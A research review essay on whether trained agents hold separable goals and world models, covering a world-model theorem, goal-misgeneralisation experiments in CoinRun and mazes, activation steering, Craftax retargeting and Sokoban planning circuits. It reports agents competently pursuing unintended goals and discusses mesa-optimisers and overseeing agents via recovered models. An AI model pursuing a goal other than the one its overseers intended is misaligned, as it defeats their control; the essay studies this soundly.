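Scores also depend on how researchers reword the instructions. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), success on a dedicated set of paraphrases ranged from 51% to 82%. The model with the best average across all the changes in LIBERO-Plus came fourth on the paraphrases.

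*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) proposes a planner that turns each instruction into commands for a separate action module, so unusual wording never reaches that module. The commands are more uniform than the instructions, but the action module still has to obey them. Chen and colleagues' training on paired demonstrations addresses obedience more directly, because it penalises a robot for making the same movement regardless of the scene. An equivalent remedy for ignored instructions would pair the same scene with different instructions.

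### Inside an agent with a written goal

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied both the behaviour and the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, as it navigated grids written as text. The prompt described the task, the grid marked the goal square, and the model moved one square at a time after reasoning in words. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and from open floors to mazes.

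The model chose a shortest-path move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Arghal and colleagues then reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and in another test exchanged the starting square and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference. This exchange is almost a swap test, and its result suggests that the model responds to the marked goal instead of favouring certain parts of the grid. However, the test moves the agent as well as the goal and compares average performance, so it doesn't show where the agent goes when only the goal moves.

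Other objects could distract the model. When a door blocked the way, it collected the key and reached the goal in every trial. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of trials, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When a grid had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of trials. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. This resembles a mild form of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, although here the model usually reached the stated goal as well.

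Arghal and colleagues next trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. Given a square's coordinates and the activations at the end of the prompt, a probe predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. A small neural network probe was right about 70% of the time. On 11-by-11 grids its accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations. The neural network placed the agent and goal within two squares of their true positions on average, even on the largest grids, but recovered much less about the walls.

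These activations came from general formatting tokens after the grid, so the model had carried the goal's approximate location beyond the text where it first appeared. This makes the result stronger than one from a probe that reads an instruction's words directly. But the probe is also a neural network, so it may have computed some of the map itself.

The model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map 82.5% of the time. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% made sense on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many errors come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. The 57.9% figure needs a comparison with chance, since two of the four possible moves often lead towards a goal. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one, so the probe had missed some of the information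 the model used.

After the model had reasoned, a probe's accuracy on the map fell from 75% to 60%, while a decoder's accuracy on the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Before reasoning, the decoder also predicted the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guesses. The activations therefore contained some information about a longer route, but the decoder could not reliably recover a detailed plan from them.

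Finally, the researchers tried to change the model's behaviour by replacing some of its activations with those from a grid in which the agent or the goal had moved. Editing a single layer at the formatting tokens had no effect. The edits changed the model's choice of moves only when they covered every layer, at either the grid's tokens or the token just before the answer. Replacing every layer at the grid's tokens is close to giving the model a different grid, and replacing every layer just before the answer may only supply a different move, so neither edit isolates a goal that the rest of the network uses. These experiments were preliminary, and a more targeted edit might still find such a goal.

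### What a high multi-task score establishes

A high score is evidence that an agent uses its goal input only if an agent without that input could not score as high. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer can always identify the game from the screen, so it could score just as high without a goal input. In XLand, the same room can come with many different goal formulas, so an agent that couldn't see its goal would score much lower.

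Researchers could measure behavioural separation by running a swap test on every goal and putting the results in a table, with a row for each goal given and a column for each goal achieved. An obedient agent would have its high numbers on the diagonal, while a robot that always reaches for the soup would have them all in the soup column. An average score uses only the diagonals of many such tables, so it can't distinguish a clumsy agent from one that competently pursues the wrong goal.

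Even a perfect diagonal would not show that the goal is held in a separate part of the network. Showing that would require an edit inside the network.

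## Must an agent that succeeds at many goals have learned how its environment works?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent succeeds at a wide enough range of goals, one can reconstruct the environment's dynamics from the agent's choices alone. One can therefore infer something about what the agent has learned without looking inside it. The result holds however the agent was built or trained, so it also covers networks that have no explicit world model.

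### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its dynamics never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole current state, and its policy is deterministic, so the same goal and history always lead to the same action. The nine-square grid meets all the conditions on the environment.

A goal is a list of subgoals to achieve in order. Each subgoal specifies certain states or actions and whether they must occur now, at the next step or eventually. The number of subgoals is the goal's *depth*, *n*. A goal can also include several alternative lists, and the agent succeeds by completing any one of them. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

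The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It has a *failure rate*, *δ*, if for every goal up to the maximum depth

*P*(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − *δ*) × *P*(the best possible agent achieves it)

If the best possible agent would complete a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 must complete it at least 60% of the time. The agent has no time limit.

### A bet that reveals a probability

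Suppose that the grid's floor is slippery. A step right from square 1 takes the agent to square 2 with probability 0.7, and otherwise leaves it where it was. The agent can't report this probability, but a goal with two alternatives makes it place a bet:

- move up first, then step right from square 1 ten times and reach square 2 *at most k* times; or
- move down first, then step right from square 1 ten times and reach square 2 *more than k* times.

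After its first move, the agent can't improve its odds. It has to keep returning to square 1, which it can always do eventually, and chance determines the number of successes. The first move therefore shows which alternative the agent is betting on. The chances of winning are as follows.

| *k* | At most *k* successes | More than *k* successes | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than 5 |
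| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most 8 |

As *k* rises from 0, a perfect agent bets on "more than *k*" until *k* = 7, when it switches. It switches at the median number of successes, which is always close to the number of tries times the probability. A switch at 7 out of 10 means the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74, and more tries would narrow the range.

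An imperfect agent may switch in the wrong place, but its failure rate limits how far off it can be. With a failure rate of 0.5, it can pick the worse bet only if that bet is at least half as likely to win as the better one. It can therefore switch at 6, where the worse bet has a 0.35 chance of winning and the better one 0.65, but not at 5, where the chances are 0.15 and 0.85. It must switch at 6, 7 or 8.

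Repeating the procedure for every state, action and possible next state estimates all the dynamics. The original grid is deterministic, so one try per question is enough. A wall blocks the step right from square 5 to square 6, so an agent that bets on making that step always loses. An agent with a failure rate below 1 therefore can't choose that bet, and its choices reveal where the wall is.

### How accurate the recovered model is

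The main theorem limits the error in the estimate *p̂* of a transition probability *p*:

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

For a probability of 0.7 and an agent that always does as well as possible, the error is at most about 0.22 at a depth of 10 and 0.065 at a depth of 100. Each try adds two subgoals to the depth, one for making the move and one for its outcome, and the opening move adds one more. The ten-try bet therefore has a depth of 21 and an error of at most about 0.145. The bet in the example gave a smaller error than that because the formula has to hold for every failure rate below 1. For nearly perfect agents and long goals, Richens and colleagues show that the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*.

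Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 satisfies the same limit of 0.065 if its guarantee extends to a depth of 991. However, the theorem doesn't require an agent to know about rare events. Suppose a step has a 1% chance of landing the agent in a ditch. In 49 tries, which take a depth of 99, the chance of no falls is 61%. A perfect agent therefore bets on "at most *k*" for every *k*, exactly as it would if falls were impossible. Jin and colleagues' guarantee for reward-free exploration had a similar gap.

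### Goals that require no model

Richens and colleagues' second theorem is about goals that the agent must achieve on its next step. Suppose that a green button lights a lamp with probability 0.6 and a red button lights it with probability 0.5. The best policy for lighting the lamp is to press green, but that would also be true if the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1. From this choice, we can infer only that green is at least as likely as red to light the lamp, which doesn't limit either probability by itself. Richens and colleagues prove that the same is true of every such goal, so even a perfect agent of this kind needs no world model.

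Many goal-conditioned agents have goals that neither theorem covers, such as eventually reaching a given state. This goal has a depth of 1, which is too low for the main theorem, and the agent has more than one step to achieve it, which rules out the other theorem. For example, an agent that forever repeats a fixed tour of all nine squares eventually reaches whichever square it is given. Its failure rate for these goals is 0, yet it ignores the goal input and never learns about the wall. Discounting later rewards would penalise this agent for its detours. The bets would also expose it, because their two alternatives require different first moves and the better one changes with *k*.

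### Recovering the model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour ranging from 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length, each trained on a different record. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Training steps | Bets up to depth 10 | Up to depth 100 | Up to depth 600 |
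|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The procedure still worked, and it produced more accurate models from agents that could handle deeper goals with a low average failure rate. The error fell roughly as one over the square root of the depth of those goals.

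This experiment is weaker evidence than it may appear, because all of the agents were model-based. Each one estimated the dynamics from its training record and used that estimate to plan its bets. The procedure used only the agent's choices, but the researchers already knew there was a model to find. Bets beyond a depth of 100 hardly helped because they could only measure the agent's estimates more precisely, including their errors. A more demanding test would use a network trained without a model. Richens and colleagues note that several groups have built agents that can follow new goals written in this kind of logic, and suggest trying the procedure on those.

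### Simpler goals and less reliable agents

The ten-try bet is a complicated goal because it must list all 1,024 possible orders of success and failure. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough. The agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. If the probability of success on each try is 0.7, three successes in a row (0.343) are more likely than one failure (0.3), but four in a row (0.240) are less likely. Correct choices in both cases show that the probability is between 0.68 and 0.72. With these bets, the error shrinks in proportion to log *n*/*n*. Richens and colleagues used bets of this form in their experiment, although they had proved only a weaker guarantee for them.

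Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that choose randomly between actions, if their failure rate is below 0.5. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a fair coin for every bet would choose the better alternative half the time. That is enough to keep its failure rate at 0.5 or less, but its choices would reveal nothing about the environment.

Both versions require the agent to be competent at every goal in the set. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only a low average shortfall across the bets, which is more realistic and closer to what the experiment measured. The proof depends on how much a wrong bet costs:

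shortfall = *w* × 4*m*/(1 + 2*m*)

Here *w* is the probability that the agent picks the worse bet, and *m* is how far the better bet's chance of winning is above one half. In the ten-try example, always picking the worse bet reduces the success rate by 38% from the best possible at *k* = 7, and by 97% at *k* = 9. An agent with a low average shortfall can therefore often choose wrongly when the two bets have similar chances of winning, but it must get most of the lopsided bets right, and those are enough to locate the switch approximately. Under this weaker assumption, more tries no longer remove all of the error. If the average shortfall is 2%, Nayebi's limit on the average error never falls below 0.02.

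Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that it is unrealistic to assume a single failure rate for all goals. They prove that for any failure rate below 1, a less-than-optimal agent does worse than that rate on some goal, possibly a very deep one. Small shortfalls multiply, so an agent that is 99% as reliable as the best possible one at each of 100 subgoals completes the whole list only 37% as often. This doesn't contradict the original theorem, which sets a maximum depth, but it casts doubt on obtaining perfect accuracy by making the goals ever deeper. The proof covers only deterministic agents that ignore their history, which are at a disadvantage with long lists anyway because they may have no record of which subgoals they have completed.

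Lu and colleagues instead give a guarantee for each transition. If the agent is good at the bets about one transition, its choices give an accurate probability for that transition, however badly it does elsewhere. An agent that books flights online could accurately predict what happens when it submits a payment form but be poor at predicting what the rest of the site does. Their procedure takes the true probability as an input, so a tester can use it to check what an agent has learned about an environment the tester already understands, but not to discover the dynamics of an unfamiliar one.

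### When the agent can't see the whole state

Richens and colleagues leave open what happens when the agent can't observe everything that matters. Cifuentes proves that his version of the theorem still holds, even for an agent that sees the same thing everywhere, because the goals still refer to the true states. The agent needs to know only the odds for the opening bet. After the first move, it can wander at random and will eventually make all its tries without knowing it. Cifuentes points out that a penalty for taking a long time might make the result false. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, a completely blind agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the dynamics.

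Nayebi uses goals of that second kind, in which the agent bets on what it will observe after a given series of actions. A simple bet on whether something will happen isn't enough, because the best choice is the same whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi therefore gives the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. The agent should switch to the lottery when the lottery's chance exceeds the event's. With *K* evenly spaced lotteries,

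average squared error ≤ 2 × average shortfall + 1/(4*K*²)

For a perfect agent and ten lotteries, this corresponds to a typical error of at most 0.05. The method recovers the agent's predictions of its future observations. Different hidden states and dynamics can produce the same observations, so these predictions may not be enough to identify either.

Nayebi also shows that such an agent needs memory. Suppose a door opens 90% of the time after a green light and 10% of the time after a red one, and the light has gone out before the agent has to bet. An agent whose memory is the same in both cases must place the same bet in both, so it will be badly wrong in one of them, and its average shortfall across the two will be 44%. Nayebi derives further results about modularity and about tracking which of several regimes is in force. All these conclusions depend on which bets the agent faces. If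 no goal depended on the colour of the light, the agent could forget it without doing any worse.

### Knowledge that no goal requires

Even an agent that knows the dynamics perfectly may be unable to tell what would have happened if it had acted differently. Nayebi gives an example with two actions, 0 and 1, after each of which the next state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In one version, a hidden coin toss determines the next state and the action has no effect. In the other, the toss determines whether the next state matches the action. Suppose the agent chose 0 and the next state was 1. If it had chosen 1 with the same toss, the next state would still have been 1 in the first version, but 0 in the second. The transition probabilities are the same in both versions, so no amount of success at these goals shows which one the agent is in.

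An agent can also plan for any goal without knowing what causes what within a single state, as long as the environment stays the same. If a thermostat's display and the room's temperature always change together, for example, the transition probabilities may not be enough to determine which one drives the other. The agent may need to know this if someone breaks the display. In 2024, Richens and Everitt proved that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. An agent with a replaceable goal could therefore still fail when its surroundings change.

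### Information in a policy and a part of a network

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents". This is correct if an agent counts as having a model whenever someone could work out the environment's dynamics from its policy. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show how the agent uses the model, or that it uses the model to plan. The theorem also doesn't show that any part of the agent represents the dynamics.

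An agent could follow an enormous lookup table that lists the right action for every goal and every history. It would satisfy the theorem, and the procedure would recover the dynamics from the table's entries. For the slippery step, the entries for *k* from 0 to 6 would be "down" and those from 7 to 10 would be "up". But the number 0.7 isn't written anywhere in the table, and the agent never uses one entry to work out another. If the floor became less slippery, someone would have to correct the entries one by one. The agent with nine separate routines works the same way on a smaller scale.

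No real network could store such a table for every possible goal. The nine-square grid has 36 combinations of square and move, so a single subgoal can specify any of about 69 billion sets of them, and subgoals can also be combined into lists. A network that did well at all these goals would have to use what they have in common, which makes some shared knowledge likely. But this argument assumes that the network's size is limited, and the theorem does not. The proof uses only a handful of bets for each transition, and a table could hold those. A network can also share knowledge between goals without keeping it separate from the goal, as in the bit-flipping puzzle.

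The theorem can't establish behavioural separation, because it assumes that the agent competently pursues whichever goal it receives. A robot arm that ignores its instructions doesn't meet this assumption. The procedure is a long series of swap tests at the input. Because the tester supplies the goal, the agent's choices show what it knows about the environment but not how it represents the goal.

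Richens and colleagues add that the activations of any sufficiently general agent must contain a world model, since the activations determine its choices. This is true of the activations for many goals taken together. But each bet is only a choice between two alternatives, so during any one episode the network may represent no more than its current goal requires. A researcher who examined the activations for a single goal might find no trace of the rest of the environment. Conversely, an agent might represent the dynamics accurately but plan badly. Its bets would then be poor, and a probe might find knowledge that the procedure missed.

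The theorem also applies to an agent that has finished learning, in an environment that doesn't change. Under those conditions, one map and nine correct routines lead to the same choices, so the bets can't show which the agent has. The two would lead to different choices only if the agent had to learn something new, such as that the wall has gone.

The recovered model might still help someone who wants to change the goal. They could give it to a planner with a new reward, as with an explicit world model, without changing the original agent. Richens and colleagues suggest using recovered models to oversee agents in environments that people don't understand well. At present this would be practical only in small environments. The nine-square grid has 324 combinations of square, move and destination to ask about, but an environment with a million states and ten actions has ten trillion. Richens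 and colleagues leave more scalable methods to future work.

None of this applies to an agent that has only had one goal. Suppose the agent in the grid trained only to reach square 6 by the shortest route. It never has a reason to step left from square 5, so its choices don't show where that step leads, and it has no goal input that someone could change to find out.

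## Can the goal of an agent trained on one fixed reward be found and changed?

Swapping the goal of an agent trained on one fixed reward requires changing the network's internals, and training may not have stored the goal in any one place. Three research groups have tried this or something close to it, one with an agent that runs through mazes, one with an agent that gathers resources in a survival game, and one with an agent that pushes boxes. The maze agent sometimes pursues the wrong goal even when no one has edited it.

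### Staying competent while pursuing the wrong thing

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese to random places, the agent ignored it and ran to the corner. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, which happens when an agent still acts capably in a new situation but earns little reward because it appears to be pursuing something else. If an agent gets stuck or wanders at random, that is a failure of capability instead.

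To tell the two failures apart, Langosco and colleagues calculated how likely the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some reward, and how likely it would be if it were following a fixed rule with no objective. In a small grid, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent that kept going to the goal's old position was pursuing a reward. For an agent that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere, the probability was 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so in the mazes and video games the researchers inferred the goal from watching the agent.

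That inference can be uncertain. In CoinRun, a game of running and jumping, the agent earned a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and went to the end, so it might have learned either to go right or to go to the wall. To find out which, they made the wall permeable. The agent walked through it all 114 times it got there, so it had learned to go right.

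The agent was rewarded for reaching the coin, but its policy went right. Its value function, which guided the policy's training, gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, whether or not a coin was there. Someone who read the value function to find the agent's goal would have misjudged what the agent was about to do.

More varied training helps. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle coins anywhere in the level. The maze agent needed more variation, and kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a simplified version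 of this maze to study how to prevent this failure.

Behaviour in the maze can't show whether an agent's knowledge and goal are separate. Goal misgeneralisation suggests that they are, since the agent still navigates well but heads for the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues say that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding the dynamics, and goals to the reward function. But a network could behave this way without containing a goal that anyone could remove. It might have learned only which turns tend to lead up and to the right, in which case it would have no destination separate from its skill at navigating.

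### Eleven channels that track the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of one of Langosco and colleagues' agents. The agent is a network with 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. It was trained on 100,000 mazes, with the cheese placed at random within the five-by-five region in the top right corner.

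They first asked whether they could predict when the agent would go for the cheese. Most mazes have a *decision square*, where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. In about 5,000 such mazes with the cheese outside its training region, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so someone who always predicted "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model was right 82.4% of the time. It used the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. The agent was more likely to go for nearby cheese.

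Straight-line distance to the cheese shouldn't matter to an agent that knows its way around the walls. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing the cheese nearby makes the agent pursue it, and they describe the agent as having several goals that depend on context. The evidence for this trigger is weak, since prediction accuracy only drops to 81.7% when the straight-line distance from the decision square is left out. The statistics also fit an agent with a single rule that weighs the cheese against the corner by distance.

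The stronger evidence comes from the network's activations. About halfway through, the network has 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. By looking at the channels while they moved the cheese, the researchers found eleven in which a patch of high activation moved with it. They tested whether these channels affect behaviour by *resampling*:

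1. They ran the network on one maze and noted its preferred move at the decision square.
2. They ran it on a different maze and recorded the eleven channels.
3. They ran it on the original maze again, with the recorded values in those channels and everything else computed as usual.

If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, resampling should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Resampling changed the preferred move in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 40% is hard to judge by itself, because the old and new cheese positions can require the same first move.

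A finer measurement weakens the result somewhat. Resampling the eleven channels changed the probabilities of the agent's moves, averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, by 1.26% when the cheese positions were unrelated and by 0.88% when they matched. For eleven other channels picked at random, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%, with no sign that the position mattered. So the original eleven channels track the cheese's position, but they also track something else, which accounts for much of the effect of resampling them.

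### Redirecting the mouse with one number

The researchers next tried to steer the agent by hand. They picked the activation in channel 55 at the position corresponding to the square they wanted the mouse to visit, and set it to a large positive value (+5.5). This changed only one of the 32,768 activations at this point in the network. The mouse often went towards the chosen square and ignored the real cheese. In other cases it ignored the edit, much as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

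To measure this, they removed the cheese and targeted every open square in turn. Their score for a target is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to it:

path probability = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

For two moves with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the score is the square root of 0.36, or 0.6. On 13-by-13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all eleven channels, with a smaller value in each, gave 0.695. These scores are not success rates. If every move had a probability of 0.647, the agent would complete a ten-move path without deviating 1.3% of the time, or 2.6% of the time at 0.695. The true success rates are probably higher than these percentages, because an agent that pauses or takes a wrong turn can still correct itself and arrive. The edits raised the score at every distance from the agent's usual route to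 the top right corner, but squares far from that route remained hard to target.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other circuits for tracking cheese that they didn't find. Real cheese affects all of these circuits, while an edit to eleven channels leaves the others unaffected. A single large activation value may also be a poor imitation of the pattern that real cheese produces.

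### A goal, or the place where the cheese is?

Mini and colleagues describe the network's goal representations as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". Their edits to the cheese-tracking channels changed where the agent went, but the agent may still have been seeking cheese, with a false impression of where it was. Similarly, telling someone that a shop has moved changes where they walk without changing what they want to buy.

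Their other experiments favour this reading. They computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with the cheese in a maze and without it. Subtracting the vector made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, and in several mazes, though not all, the agent behaved as it would have if the cheese were hidden. Adding the vector did not change how often the agent went for the cheese, though it should have done so if the vector represented how strongly the agent was drawn to cheese. A vector from one maze also worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. This fits a record of the cheese's location better than a desire for cheese, which should apply wherever the cheese is.

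They made a similar vector for the corner by comparing the original maze with a version whose open squares extended further into the top right. Adding the vector drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did nothing. The researchers suspect that the network represents how much priority to give the corner, which would be closer to a goal. However, the vector came from a change in what the agent saw, so it too could represent a feature of the maze.

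The cheese's position in the image works much like a goal input for this agent. The agent was always rewarded for reaching the cheese, whose location varied from maze to maze, but only within a corner. The edits show that the network represents this location in a form that later layers use, but not that it represents the goal of seeking cheese in a form that someone could change to make the agent seek something else.

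### The Craftax agent

Thomas Bush's *Searching for Goals* looked for that kind of goal in an agent trained in a more varied world, the game Craftax. It was a small-scale test of Wentworth's proposal to retarget an agent's search. Craftax is a two-dimensional survival game in which an agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters, and earns rewards for a long list of achievements. Many achievements depend on earlier ones, so Bush hoped the game would encourage long-term reasoning that could serve different goals. He trained a transformer with about 5 million parameters for a billion steps. The transformer has no explicit world model and chooses actions from a record of recent observations.

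Bush trained linear probes on the agent's activations to identify which of several goals it was pursuing. The probes were accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw observation. In Craftax, what the agent sees and carries usually makes the next sensible task obvious. Bush then edited the activations along the probes' directions, but the agent did not switch to other goals.

The probe results don't fully support Bush's conclusion that the agent doesn't appear to represent explicit goals. When the observation already reveals the task, a probe can't outperform the baseline by much even if the network stores a goal. The failed edits are better evidence, but they rule out only goals stored along the directions these probes found.

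He had more success with the weights:

1. He continued training the agent for 50 million steps with a new reward, such as one for killing cows, making torches or building bridges across water. A penalty discouraged changes to the weights.
2. He ranked the weights by how much they had changed.
3. He copied only the most-changed ones into the original agent, and left the rest as they were.
4. He measured how much of the new reward this agent earned over 1,000 episodes.

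Copying 500 to 50,000 of the fully retrained agent's 5 million weights (0.01% to 1%) into the original agent was enough for the original to do as well on the new reward as the retrained one.

Those weights may not be where the agent keeps its goal. The penalty pushed training to produce the new behaviour with as little change as possible, so the small set of changed weights is partly a result of the method. The new rewards were also for behaviour that the original reward already encouraged. Most were for tasks that earn a reward in the ordinary game the first time the agent completes them, and the others were for actions that help it get around. The transplant may only have made the agent do these things more readily.

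Bush calls the weight results inconclusive. He thinks the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals rather than a general ability to reason towards whatever goal someone supplies. Seeing coal, for example, might trigger behaviour useful for collecting coal, and retraining would strengthen that trigger. He found no common set of "goal weights" that could point the agent at an arbitrary target, and different goals seemed to have their own sets. This is closer to the nine separate routines than to one map with a movable goal.

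His reading would be easier to test with a goal that takes a long and unfamiliar series of steps. Strengthening a few reflexes shouldn't be enough to reach such a goal, but an agent with a general planner could reach it once someone changed the planner's target. Until someone runs that test, the failed edits don't show whether this agent lacks such a planner or Bush's method missed it.

### Planning in Sokoban

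An agent trained on one reward can learn to plan, as researchers have shown with Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), a convolutional network with a memory. The version used in most later studies passes through its three layers three times before each move. The DRC has no explicit world model, yet it rivals agents that have one. It also solves more levels if it is given extra computation before it moves. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) report a 4.7% gain from six extra thinking steps.

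Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found the plans themselves. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if ever. These probes did far better than probes on the raw observation, a comparison that the Craftax probes failed. Together, the predictions form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they become more accurate when the agent has more time to compute.

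They then altered the agent's plans in hand-made levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the direction for the long route's first move to the square where that route began. An edit counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made edits of similar size in random directions.

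| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Random edit | Agent pushes a box the long way | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plans therefore control what the agent does, at least in simple levels. Taufeeque and colleagues edited the DRC's planned box movements in difficult standard levels, and the box moved as intended in 49.3% of cases. The rate rose to 82.5% when they counted success in any of the three alternative directions that wouldn't immediately spoil the level. The agent seemed less likely to follow edits that would push a box somewhere it couldn't get out of.

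### How the network builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the planning to particular weights. Of the 96 channels in the DRC's memory, 59 hold planned movements. For example, a high value on a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Clearing these 59 channels' memory between moves lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Clearing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%, while clearing 37 randomly chosen planning channels lowered it by 41.3%.

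The plan takes shape in four steps:

1. Weights that respond to boxes and targets start short pieces of path next to them.
2. Other weights extend each piece by a square at a time, straight on if possible and round a corner if not.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
4. Where two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

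The weights in the second step encode how each move changes a position, so they contain part of the environment's dynamics. Although the agent had only one reward, it learned weights that can build a path wherever the boxes and targets are, which is important evidence that it shares knowledge across layouts. Some of this sharing comes from the design, since a convolutional network applies the same weights at every square, but training determined what those weights compute. The knowledge also extends well beyond the training levels. An agent trained on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 one after the researchers multiplied its path-extending weights by 1.4.

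Taufeeque and colleagues claim that the network is a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They interpret the strength of a planned path as a learned estimate of its value. This estimate differs from the true reward, which subtracts 0.1 for every step, because it doesn't depend on the path's length. The agent still tends to take short paths, since these are usually the first to connect a box with a target.

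Their 2024 study found no evidence that the DRC compares the values of competing plans, though with low confidence. The later study found that paths compete, which supports the claim that the network searches in some sense. It is more doubtful that path strength counts as a value. Path strength reflects whether a path is open and connected, and an agent could use it to choose a route without representing how good the outcome would be.

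### Why a new plan is not a new goal

In the nine-square grid, making an agent go from square 5 to square 6 by the lower route instead of the upper one changes its plan but not its goal. The Sokoban edits had much the same effect. Bush and colleagues counted an edit as successful only if the agent went on to solve the level, so in every success in their table the agent still pursued its original goal.

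Taufeeque and colleagues found that when they forced a worse plan on the agent and then stopped editing, it usually made a better plan and followed that instead. One would expect this if something else in the network, which the edits hadn't touched, determines what counts as a good plan. They also offer a less interesting explanation, which is that they edited one square at a time, so the activations at other squares still contained the old plan. In another test, they tried to change which target the agent would aim for next, which is closer to changing a goal, though still only a subgoal. This worked in just 4.6% of cases.

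The 2025 study suggests that the final goal might be in the weights that respond to a target's colour by starting a path there. These weights make the backward half of each plan start at the targets. Several channels also mark where the targets are. Editing those channels would probably make the agent push a box onto an empty square, much as an edit sent the mouse to imaginary cheese. To give the agent the goal of putting boxes in the corners of the room, someone would have to change the path-starting weights so that they started paths at corners. The weights that extend paths might then work as before. If so, knowledge and goal would be separable in this network, but the goal would be in its weights, and none of these studies tried to change it.

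### Comparing the three agents

The table compares the edits as swap tests and lists how much training on the new goal each one needed.

| What the researchers changed | What the agent did | Did it get a new final goal? | Training on the new goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze: activations that track the cheese | Often headed for the chosen square | Probably not, only a false location | None |
| Craftax: activations, using probes | Did not take up another goal | No | None |
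| Craftax: up to 1% of the weights | Matched the retrained agent on the new reward | Possibly, or stronger reflexes | 50 million steps |
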